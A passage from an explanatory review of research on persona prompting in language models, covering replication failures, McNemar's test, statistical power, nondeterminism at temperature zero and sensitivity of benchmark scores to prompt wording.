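The prompts seem to have changed as well. The 2024 version used four templates. Two assigned the role to the model ("You are a/an [role]" and "Imagine you are a/an [role]"), and two assigned it to the model's conversation partner (for example, "You are talking to a/an [role]"). Elsewhere the text gives "You are talking to your boss" as an example prompt. None of the four templates has that form, so the example is probably left over from an earlier set. The full design required about 14 million answers across all templates and models.

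Third, the team changed how it supported its conclusion. The first version's headline result was a percentage improvement. The second version relied on mixed-effects regression, which estimates each role's effect across all the models while allowing for differences in their accuracy. With this method, a large effect in one model is less likely to be mistaken for a general one.

In a test using the same method, roles from the same field as the question, such as a lawyer for a question on law, did better than roles from other fields by 0.4 percentage points. With so many answers, even a difference that small was statistically significant. But the test compared lawyers with other roles, such as doctors and blacksmiths, so it does not show that a lawyer does better than no persona.

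The two versions don't show why the result reversed, because the models, the prompts and the analysis all changed between them. Newer models may no longer need roles, the first result may have been a chance finding, or better statistics alone may have made it disappear. To separate these causes, somebody would have to run the old prompts on the new models and the new prompts on the old ones, and analyse all the results in the same way. The later version deserves more weight because it tested three times as many models and went through peer review, not because it came later.

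The 2024 result also does not refute Kong and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues used other models and a shorter prompt, and they instructed the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to reply with only the number of the chosen option. A model that follows this instruction cannot write out its reasoning, so if roles raise accuracy by encouraging written reasoning, this experiment could not have detected the effect. Half of the templates also gave the model an audience instead of an identity. If "You are a lawyer" helped slightly and "You are talking to a lawyer" did not, averaging the two would hide part of the benefit.

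The experiment is much stronger evidence against the idea that personas help a model access its knowledge. Expert knowledge should matter most on exam questions like these, and any such help should appear whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. But accuracy was only a fraction of a point higher with a role from the right field than with one from the wrong field.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) still cites the first version as evidence that social roles outperform a generic assistant. It also cites the 2024 version, as if it were a separate study, but only as an example of work that relies on hand-written templates. Its literature review does not mention that the team behind both versions had withdrawn its positive conclusion two years earlier.

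### A replication of five prompting techniques

Both versions of that paper came from the same team. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), an outside team, tested expert prompting and four other findings about prompts in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* They compared research on language models with psychology before its replication crisis, and predicted that the reported improvements would not hold up in a slightly different set-up.

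They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The questions came from five benchmarks covering common sense, arithmetic, science, and trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Many benchmark questions were faulty. In CommonsenseQA, for example, 10.9% had punctuation errors that a simple program could find. So the team picked 150 sound questions from each benchmark by hand, 750 in all. The models could reason before giving a final answer after a fixed marker, and the researchers checked their software's scoring by hand.

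The expert technique came from a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, who called it ExpertPrompting and wrote that it could "drastically" improve answer quality. The other techniques were asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career", and giving the question twice. The last finding tested was that models give worse answers to users who appear poorly educated.

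| Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy | Statistically significant overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert description | +1% | No (p = 0.21) |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0% | No (p = 0.8) |
| Emotional appeal | +1% | No (p = 0.74) |
| Highly educated user | −1% | No (p = 0.20) |
| Poorly educated user | −1% | No (p = 0.27) |
| Question given twice | Gains varied by model | Only for the two Llama 3 models |

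For the expert description, the test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.8 points if one treats all 4,500 answers as independent, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to +2.6 points. That rules out an average gain near ten points on these questions, but not a gain of two points.

Such a small gain would not contradict Kong and colleagues. Two of the new study's five benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, were also among their twelve tests, and they found gains of at most 2.7 points on either. The new study did not include AQuA or any puzzle like the one with last letters. The apparent conflict comes largely from comparing an average across one set of tests with the most striking results from another.

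The test was a conceptual replication of Xu and colleagues, with different models, different questions and, most importantly, a different measure. Xu and colleagues had a language model compare the quality of answers with and without the expert description, rather than counting correct answers, and it rated the expert version better 48.5% of the time. An answer can be more detailed or better organised without being more accurate, so both findings could be true. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes are hard to compare because the measures differ.

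Their expert prompts were also unlike job titles. The published example, written for a common-sense question, praises the model's "common sense" and its ability to simplify complicated ideas, but names no occupation. This is a persona in a loose sense, so a null result for such descriptions does not necessarily apply to "You are a mathematician".

Kong and colleagues thought that a role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning. In 2022, asking for such reasoning produced average gains of about 36% across many models. Two years later, the same prompt made no difference on average. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers now train models to reason step by step by default, which would make the request redundant. A role that works by prompting the same behaviour would then be redundant too.

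They also measured the length of the answers, which Kong and colleagues had not. With the step-by-step request, GPT-4o's answers grew from an average of 531 characters to 931, while its accuracy changed by about 0.01%. The team saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5, which often answers briefly unless asked to explain. So longer reasoning alone did not raise accuracy on these questions, and a persona that only lengthened the answer would not have helped. Some of the tests may have been too easy to show a benefit, since accuracy on the trick questions was already close to perfect.

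### Later tests and reasoning models

Other work since 2024 gives little support for a general gain. According to *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025), Han and Wang found in 2024 that putting a role before a maths question does not always help and sometimes lowers accuracy. This setup is close to the single-prompt version of the maths teacher, which had gained 3.6 points on AQuA.

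*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* compared prompts with and without roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. An AI judge that could not see the prompts scored GPT-4o mini's answers for accuracy on a five-point scale. The average was 4.054 without a role and 4.052 with a simple expert role such as "You are an expert economist". More elaborate roles, selected to suit each question, scored 3.986 and 4.005. A judge's rating is a cruder measure than an answer key, but there is no sign of a benefit here, and Hu and colleagues found that expert personas lowered accuracy on factual questions.

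All the models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI has retired the version of ChatGPT behind the original AQuA result, so nobody can replicate it exactly. Developers would learn more from testing whether roles help current reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Most of the benefit should have disappeared if roles helped mainly by getting models to do this, but some could remain if roles improve the quality of the reasoning, as Kong and colleagues also suggested.

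As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the accuracy results on current reasoning models. Khan and colleagues excluded such models and list this as a limitation of their study.

*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) comes closest, although it concerns roles that ought to limit a reasoning model's ability. When the prompt assigned a role without further instructions, the reasoning scored high for coherence (1.86 to 1.95) but much lower for keeping to the role's abilities (1.27 to 1.43). The paper concludes that a role by itself does not limit the model's underlying ability. One model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, behaved much the same even when the prompt spelled out the limits.

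The older ChatGPT, by contrast, lost eight points on AQuA when given the role of a maths beginner, though the prompt had practically instructed it to make mistakes. A role that doesn't make a reasoning model worse at calculus may not make it better either, but the experiment did not test that. A direct test would need harder questions than those used in 2023, because even ChatGPT was already within a few points of a perfect score on several of the old arithmetic sets.

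## Chance error and the number of questions a study needs

With the most successful maths-teacher prompt, ChatGPT answered 162 of AQuA's 254 questions correctly, compared with 136 without a persona. Six of the 26 extra correct answers came when the last sentence was added to the prompt. To judge whether chance could explain either difference, we need to know how many questions changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which we can't work out from accuracy scores alone.

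### Why a repeatable result is still uncertain

Because Kong and colleagues set the temperature to zero, a rerun should give the same scores, 136 and 162. But developers want to know the size of the persona effect on algebra problems in general, and that is still uncertain because a different set of 254 problems would have given a different result.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers exactly, the number right would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of two means very little. The exception is a test whose exact questions are all that matters, such as a driving theory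 test with a published list. (Real benchmarks are not truly random samples, so the standard error is better read as a minimum.)

### The error of a paired comparison

A study that asks the same questions with and without a persona can score each question +1 if the persona turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if whether the answer is right doesn't change. Questions scored +1 or −1 are called discordant. The persona effect is the average score, b − c, where b is the share of all questions scored +1 and c is the share scored −1.

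The variance of these scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the average square is b + c. Dividing the variance by the number of questions, n, and taking the square root gives

standard error of the gain = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

The error therefore depends mostly on the discordant share, b + c. A persona that corrects 26 answers and spoils none has the same effect as one that corrects 51 and spoils 25, but the second result is much less certain. The table applies the formula to AQuA for three possible numbers of discordant questions.

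| Discordant questions | Gain of 26 questions (10.2 points): standard error | 95% interval | Gain of 6 questions (2.4 points): standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (10%) | 1.9 | 6.5 to 14.0 | 2.0 | −1.6 to 6.3 |
| 52 (20%) | 2.8 | 4.8 to 15.7 | 2.8 | −3.2 to 7.9 |
| 76 (30%) | 3.4 | 3.6 to 16.8 | 3.4 | −4.4 to 9.1 |

If the answers under the two prompts were unrelated, about 49% of the questions would be answered correctly under only one of them, and the standard error of the larger gain would be 4.3 points. Treating the scores as two separate tests gives the same standard error.

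### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a significance test for this kind of data in 1947. It ignores the questions that did not change, since they favour neither prompt. If the persona had no effect, each discordant question would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that the same number of tosses would split at least as unevenly as the discordant questions did. When there are several dozen of them, an approximation works well:

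z = (answers corrected − answers spoiled) / √(answers corrected + answers spoiled)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 means a p-value under 0.05.

With 76 discordant questions, the 26-question gain has a z of 2.98 and a p-value of about 0.003. It would lose significance only if about 176 of the 254 questions were discordant, which is hardly plausible. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore a poor explanation for the whole gain. But the test assumes that the prompt was fixed in advance, and Kong and colleagues chose theirs by its score on these same questions.

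For the six-question step, however, the p-value is at best 0.03. That assumes the extra sentence corrected six answers and spoiled none, since six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way once in 32 attempts on average. If the sentence corrected seven answers and spoiled one, the net gain is still six, but the p-value rises to 0.07.

*Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) gives the counts needed for such a test on four of the same benchmarks. Its prompt was "You are a" followed by an occupation that a language model had picked to suit the question. The standard errors and p-values below are calculated from these counts.

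| Test | Questions | Corrected | Spoiled | Discordant | Persona effect (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 254 | 40 | 35 | 30% | +2.0 | 3.4 | 0.64 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 282 | 236 | 23% | +2.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Swapped objects | 750 | 136 | 97 | 31% | +5.2 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Coin flips | 500 | 20 | 90 | 22% | −14.0 | 2.0 | below 0.001 |

The persona effect was two points on both AQuA and StrategyQA. It was borderline significant on StrategyQA, which has nine times as many questions, but indistinguishable from zero on AQuA.

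Persona studies still rarely report such tests. Khan and colleagues, whose 2026 study covered 20 models, acknowledge not running McNemar's test and advise caution about single-digit gains on small benchmarks. In their results for OpenAI's models on AQuA, the best role prompt beat the stronger of two baselines by 24 questions for GPT-4o mini, 20 for GPT-4o, six for GPT-4.1, five for GPT-4.1 nano and three for GPT-4.1 mini. A gain of five questions or fewer cannot reach significance on McNemar's exact test, because the p-value is 0.06 even when five answers improve and none get worse.

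### How many questions are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To count as significant, an observed gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that large, about half of studies would miss the threshold by chance. For 80% of studies to reach it, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

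For small gains the standard error is close to √(d/n), where d is the discordant share. Setting the gain g equal to 2.8 of these standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × d / g²

| Discordant share | To detect a gain of 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 314 questions | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 627 | 3,920 | 15,680 |
| 30% | 941 | 5,880 | 23,520 |

Halving the gain a study aims to detect quadruples the number of questions it needs. The first row probably understates the number needed for persona prompts, because Kim and colleagues found discordant shares between 22% and 31%.

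A study using AQuA's 254 questions can reliably detect a gain of at least 5.6 points if 10% of the questions are discordant, and at least 9.6 points if 30% are. A null result on AQuA is therefore no evidence against a gain of two or three points. With the 2,410 questions that Zheng and colleagues used, the smallest reliably detectable gain is 1.8 to 3.1 points for a single role and model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that a similar case, a three-point difference with a variance equivalent to about 11% discordance, requires 969 questions. It concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000, but many benchmarks have fewer. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets in language research are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

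The usual confidence interval assumes that an average over many questions follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this assumption usually makes error bars much too short on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The exact version of McNemar's test doesn't rely on it, because it calculates coin-toss probabilities directly.

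### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a real effect, and overstates the effect when it does find one. If a persona truly adds one point and a team tests it on 254 questions with a discordant share of 10%, the standard error is 2.0 points. An observed gain is then significant only if it is about 3.9 points or more, which is nearly four times the true gain.

About 7% of such studies would find a significant gain, and the average gain among them would be 4.8 points, almost five times the true value. Slightly under 1% would find a significant loss. With 7,840 questions, 80% of studies would detect the gain, and their average estimate would be 1.1 points.

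All the estimates together are unbiased, because those that are too high balance those that are too low. The exaggeration arises when people notice, publish or cite only the significant ones. A replication of a striking result from a small study will therefore probably find a smaller effect, even if the original team did everything properly.

Early priming research had this problem severely. In the survey by Mac Giolla and colleagues, the original studies had an average of 63 participants per finding. With two equal groups of that total size, an observed effect needed a Cohen's d of about 0.5 to reach significance, while the average in the replications was 0.14. A real effect of 0.14 could have been published as significant only if a study overestimated it at least threefold. There may have been no real effect at all, however, since the independent replications averaged almost exactly zero.

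The AQuA result may be a milder case. Kim and colleagues tested three models on the same 254 questions, three times each, and found average gains of 6.6 points for GPT-4, 4.9 for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and 1.8 for a later version of the ChatGPT model that had first gained 10.2. We would expect smaller gains like these if chance had somewhat inflated the first estimate. But the persona text also differed, and with standard errors of a few points, even gains of 1.8 and 10.2 do not clearly conflict.

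### Randomness between runs

Chance affects the answers as well as the choice of questions, and a temperature of zero does not completely prevent the answers from varying. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics chips and in how many questions were processed together. Across these set-ups, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of nine points on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24 and about one point on the 500 problems of MATH500.

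The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware. Usually this has no visible effect. But in one of the team's examples, the model's two most likely next words, "have" and "know", had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. On another set-up "know" came out ahead, and everything written after that point could differ. Reasoning models are the most vulnerable because they write thousands of words before answering. Repeating the calculations at higher precision (FP32) removed nearly all the variation.

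*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that these fluctuations matter for words with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and are negligible near 0 or 1. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, the variation left at temperature zero is limited to the few questions on which a model gives two options nearly equal probability. Small changes to the prompt are also most likely to flip the answers to those questions. Some of a persona's discordant questions would therefore have changed without the persona, and running the baseline twice and comparing the two runs shows how many. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

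Setting the temperature to zero can make the estimate worse. A model then gets full credit for a question it would otherwise solve 51% of the time and none for one it would solve 49% of the time, so a tiny shift in ability can change the score by a whole question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which temperature zero removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions. In another, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. The paper advises leaving the temperature unchanged, asking each question several times and averaging the results. If the model answers multiple-choice questions immediately, researchers can instead use the probability it gives to the correct option, which eliminates the chance error from sampling answers.

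Asking each question repeatedly has diminishing returns. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In a comparison of two models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, according to the same paper's calculations.

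How much repetition helps depends on which source of chance error is larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the difference needed for significance fell from 11 points with unpaired scores to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. A model with and without a persona should be at least as similar as two separate models, so persona studies should gain just as much. Collecting ten answers to each of AQuA's questions would cost little and could settle whether its last few points were real for the model tested.

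### Questions that are not independent

The formulas above count every question as a separate piece of evidence. This overstates the evidence when a study asks one question ten times, or asks ten questions about one passage, because the answers are related. A model that misunderstands the passage, for example, may get all ten questions wrong. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as a unit and allows for the similarity within it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice as large.

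*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how chance error in a model's score depends on the number of templates used to generate maths problems. Problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on 100 problems from ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

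A standard formula from survey research estimates how much the variance grows when each source supplies m questions:

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how alike the results are within a source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for the templates. At that value, using ten problems per template multiplies the variance by 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effect is smaller for programming tasks taken from the same software project, where ρ was typically only 0.03.

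The largest persona effects are ChatGPT's gains of 60 points on the last-letter test and 34 points on the coin-flip test. Each test has 500 questions, but all 500 follow a single pattern. The standard error therefore shows how well the result would hold for other names or other sequences of flips, but not for other kinds of puzzle, for which each test amounts to one example.

Several wordings of one question also form a cluster, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases to estimate error. But adding questions does not reduce the uncertainty caused by the wording of the persona. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) allowed for the choice of prompt and AI judge and found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too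 small in two applications, on safety and political ideology. Wording mattered much less on MMLU, which needs no judge. Accuracy there ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. Yet this 1.4-point range is as large as many of the disputed persona effects, and a study that tried only one wording would not detect it, even with 10,000 questions.

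## Sensitivity to wording and irrelevant details

A researcher testing whether an expert persona helps a model answer biology questions could write "You are an expert in biology," "You are a biologist" or "Act as a biology professor," which all mean much the same thing. Many persona studies try one wording per role and report the result as the effect of the role. If another wording would have given a different result, part of the reported effect is due to the wording.

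Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's score to change with wording or format that leaves the task the same. Even a short prompt has many equivalent versions, and a study that uses one prompt tests only one of them. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires for language models, varied four parts of the prompt for a single persona and a single questionnaire item, which produced 625 combinations. For example, it reworded "Is talkative" as "Has a lot to say" and labeled the answer options 1 to 5, A to E or I to V.

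### Early evidence on formats and paraphrases

The smallest changes to a prompt affect only its layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied capital letters, colons, spaces, line breaks and the labels on answer options without changing the instructions. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between two equivalent formats. These gaps are lower bounds, because testing more formats could widen them but not narrow them.

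A statistically significant difference between two models can reverse when the prompt format changes. In about 14% of comparisons between two sizes of Llama 2, changing the format reversed which model led, with a lead of at least two points in each direction. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions by McNemar's test. Each result was valid for the format tested but did not show which model was better in general.

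*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept about 200 per task. People wrote the paraphrases for the other 14. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%, so neither wording is better in general, even within one model family.

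### Frontier models from 2025

Most of the models in those studies were small, but better models can also be sensitive to such details. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. It also cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when the instructions use unfamiliar phrasing.

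*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes results for two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It tests many changes that should not affect the right answer, including adding a persona. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples. The last column gives the lowest and highest results from three ways of paraphrasing the question.

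| Model | Persona added | Emotional phrase added | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −4.0 | −4.1 | −5.7 to −4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 to +0.1 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | −5.3 | −2.1 | +1.9 to +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −14.8 | −2.5 | +1.8 to +3.2 |

The first column shows that GPT-5 lost four points with a persona, but there is no reason to attribute that loss to the persona in particular. Paraphrasing the question lowered its accuracy slightly more, and merely adding extra spaces around punctuation marks lowered it by 3.7 points. The two Llama 3.1 models are different, because the persona lowered their accuracy and every paraphrase raised it. Claude Opus 4.5 lost a point with a persona and almost nothing with paraphrases, but that difference is too small to establish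 with one run of each prompt.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these results may not hold when it reasons at length. In a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation in correct answers on MMLU to changes in the prompt. This seems to contradict Messing, who found a range of just 1.4 points across four wordings on the same benchmark and attributed 2.7% of the variance to the prompt. However, they measured different things. Romanou and colleagues counted how often the same question changed between right and wrong, and their changes included typos. Messing measured the variance of the average score, in which answers that improve and answers that get worse largely cancel out. A persona can therefore change many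 individual answers and barely move the total. (Some of the sensitivity may also come from the scoring rather than the model, a possibility that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises.)

### Thirty versions of "helpful assistant"

To test whether a persona's meaning matters, researchers need to measure how much scores vary when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas in the form "You are a" plus a description, ranging from occupations and nationalities to political figures. They also used 30 control personas: "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it generated by GPT-4, such as "supportive aide", "proficient sidekick" and "fruitful facilitator". Because the controls all mean roughly the same thing, differences in their scores should reflect wording alone.

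The models answered questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite popular misconceptions) and BBQ (a test of social bias). In every case, scores varied more across the 162 personas than across the controls, whose scores mostly stayed close to the no-persona baseline.

Comparing personas with controls gives better evidence than a significance test that covers only the personas. Luz de Araujo and Roth ran such tests too, and all the results were significant. But when they gave the models questionnaires on attitudes such as altruism and empathy, they also tested the controls, which were paraphrases of "helpful assistant". The controls produced significantly different answers for 35 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 of 49 for the personas. A significant difference between personas would therefore have been likely even if their meaning had no effect.

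Some patterns recurred across models, which would rarely happen if they were accidents of wording. "Person of atheism belief" was among the ten most accurate personas on TruthfulQA for all seven models. On MMLU, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education. These patterns suggest that the models respond to what a persona means, at least when the persona implies a level of knowledge.

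The results for experts were weaker. Averaged across models, using no persona ranked ahead of every persona and control on MMLU as a whole. On law questions, the study tested two legal personas, "lawyer" and "person in law industry". One ranked first and the other seventh, with the no-persona baseline second. A researcher who had tried only one would have concluded either that a legal persona helps or that it does harm, depending on the choice. The differences may have been tiny, since ranks don't show their size.

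The controls may vary more than realistic prompts do, since a developer might write "supportive aide" but is unlikely to write "propitious supporter" or "capable aide-de-camp". They also paraphrase only one idea, so measuring how much the wording of a biology expert persona matters would require paraphrases of that persona.

### Why the gap between best and worst misleads

In the study, GPT-3.5's best persona on TruthfulQA, "asexual person", scored 38.56 points higher than its worst, "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over all three benchmarks, GPT-3.5's gap between best and worst personas was 20.77 points. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, 4.58 points. That figure also appears to be an average over the benchmarks, so the fair comparison is with 20.77, not 38.56.

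These gaps are hard to compare with those from other studies, because the gap between the best and worst score grows with the number of prompts. The next table shows how large the gap would be on average, in standard deviations, if scores followed a bell curve.

| Prompts compared | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 4.1 |
| 162 | 5.4 |

Even if the 162 personas varied no more than the 30 controls, the gap between their highest and lowest scores would be about 30% wider because there are more of them. To show that personas matter more than wording, a study should compare standard deviations, which don't grow with the number of prompts. The conclusion of Luz de Araujo and Roth probably still holds after this correction, since the control scores also cluster visibly closer to the baseline. But the 38-point gap depends on only two of the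 162 personas, one of them a fascist answering questions about truth, so it doesn't support their conclusion.

Dividing GPT-4's gap of 4.58 points across 162 personas by the expected gap gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The same calculation for Messing's gap of 1.4 points across four wordings on MMLU gives about 0.7. The two gaps therefore reflect a similar amount of variation, even though the first is about three times as large. The comparison is rough because the models and the mix of questions differ, and four wordings allow only a rough estimate.

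Gaps between formats also need to be corrected for the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for GPT-3.5 and found a median gap of 6.4 points, nearly as large as the 7.5 points they found with ten formats. The 6.4-point gap indicates much lower sensitivity, because testing 320 formats gives far more chances of an extreme score.

### Names and favourite colours

A year later, Luz de Araujo and colleagues set out three criteria for how a model should respond to personas. They used these criteria to evaluate nine open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total.

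The first two requirements, mentioned earlier, are that a matched expert persona should do at least as well as no persona and that irrelevant details should make no difference (robustness). The third, fidelity, is that accuracy should follow the persona's described ability, so a graduate should do better than someone with only primary schooling. The fidelity score is the rank correlation between the personas' expected and observed order, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

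Expert personas met the first criterion in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 (70B) did best. When the persona matched each question's specific field, such as ancient history, the model's performance improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 (27B) did worst with the narrowest experts, which harmed its performance on 22% of tasks and improved it on 11%.

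A task "met the criterion" if it showed no significant loss, and small tasks rarely show one even when the loss is real. If the persona changes whether 20% of answers are right, a task with 200 questions can reliably detect only losses of about nine points or more. Even the largest task, with 1,351 questions, would usually have missed a true loss of two points. The 78% to 100% range therefore rules out frequent large losses, but many tasks could still have had small ones.

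More surprisingly, names and colours had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, with the largest drops close to 30 points. But the robustness measure takes the worst result among the twelve names, or among the six colours, and subtracts the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues write that the measure should be zero if irrelevant details have no effect, but chance variation would usually make it negative even then.

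Suppose names have no effect, so the thirteen prompts (twelve names and the baseline) differ only by chance. Ignoring ties, the baseline will come last in one task out of 13. In the other twelve, at least one name will score lower, so the measure will be negative 92% of the time. With six colours and a baseline, it will be negative 86% of the time. On a task with 500 questions, if 10% of answers differ between any two prompts, the average apparent loss will be 1.6 points for names and 1.3 for colours.

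Counting only significant losses removes most of these false alarms, but not all. Chance alone produces a significant loss in about 2.5% of single comparisons. The chance of at least one significant loss rises to about 16% for twelve names that share a baseline, and to about 10% for six colours. Over 27 tasks, chance would produce about four false alarms with names and three with colours. Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe no correction for picking the worst of several names or colours.

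The lowest reported figure, 14% for colours with Qwen2.5 (3B), is about four tasks, hardly more than chance would produce. The highest, 59%, is 16 tasks and occurred for colours with Llama 3.1 (70B) and for names with Llama 3.1 (8B). Picking the worst prompt can't explain that figure or a drop of almost 30 points.

The same paper's regression is better evidence because it estimates the average effect of each type of persona, rather than the worst case, across all the models and tasks. An unusually lucky baseline on one task therefore has little influence on the result. Names and colours still lowered accuracy significantly. Irrelevant details do seem to reduce these models' accuracy, though less often and less severely than the worst-case figures suggest.

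The expert personas also added a sentence to the prompt, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the harm. In the regression, broad-field experts and handwritten experts had small positive effects that were not significant, while more specialised experts brought significant gains. For all but the handwritten experts, a model wrote a new description for each question, so those results did not depend on a single sentence. But these descriptions can give hints. One of the examples the team gave the model describes an expert in applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". The task in question tests exactly that, so the description amounts to an instruction.

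In further regressions, accuracy rose by 0.7 points per level of education, 0.8 per level of specialisation and 0.2 for each step from an unrelated field to a related field to the right field. Those two steps imply a difference of 0.4 points between an expert in the right field and one in an unrelated field. Zheng and colleagues had found the same difference with other roles and questions. Differences in wording can easily hide an effect that small.

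Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not influence their answers, and having them answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. These methods made the two largest models, with at least 70 billion parameters, more robust. But across all nine models, they did not improve robustness, and they weakened the benefit of expert personas.

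### Why more questions are not enough

The choice of wording adds to the error that comes from the choice of questions. Messing gives a formula for the combined error with many terms, of which two matter most here:

error variance = wording variance / number of wordings + question variance / number of questions

The wording variance is the squared standard deviation across equivalent wordings, and the question variance is the squared standard deviation across questions. The standard error is the square root of the sum of two terms, the wording variance divided by the number of wordings and the question variance divided by the number of questions. If a study uses only one wording, the first term remains the full wording variance, however many questions the study asks.

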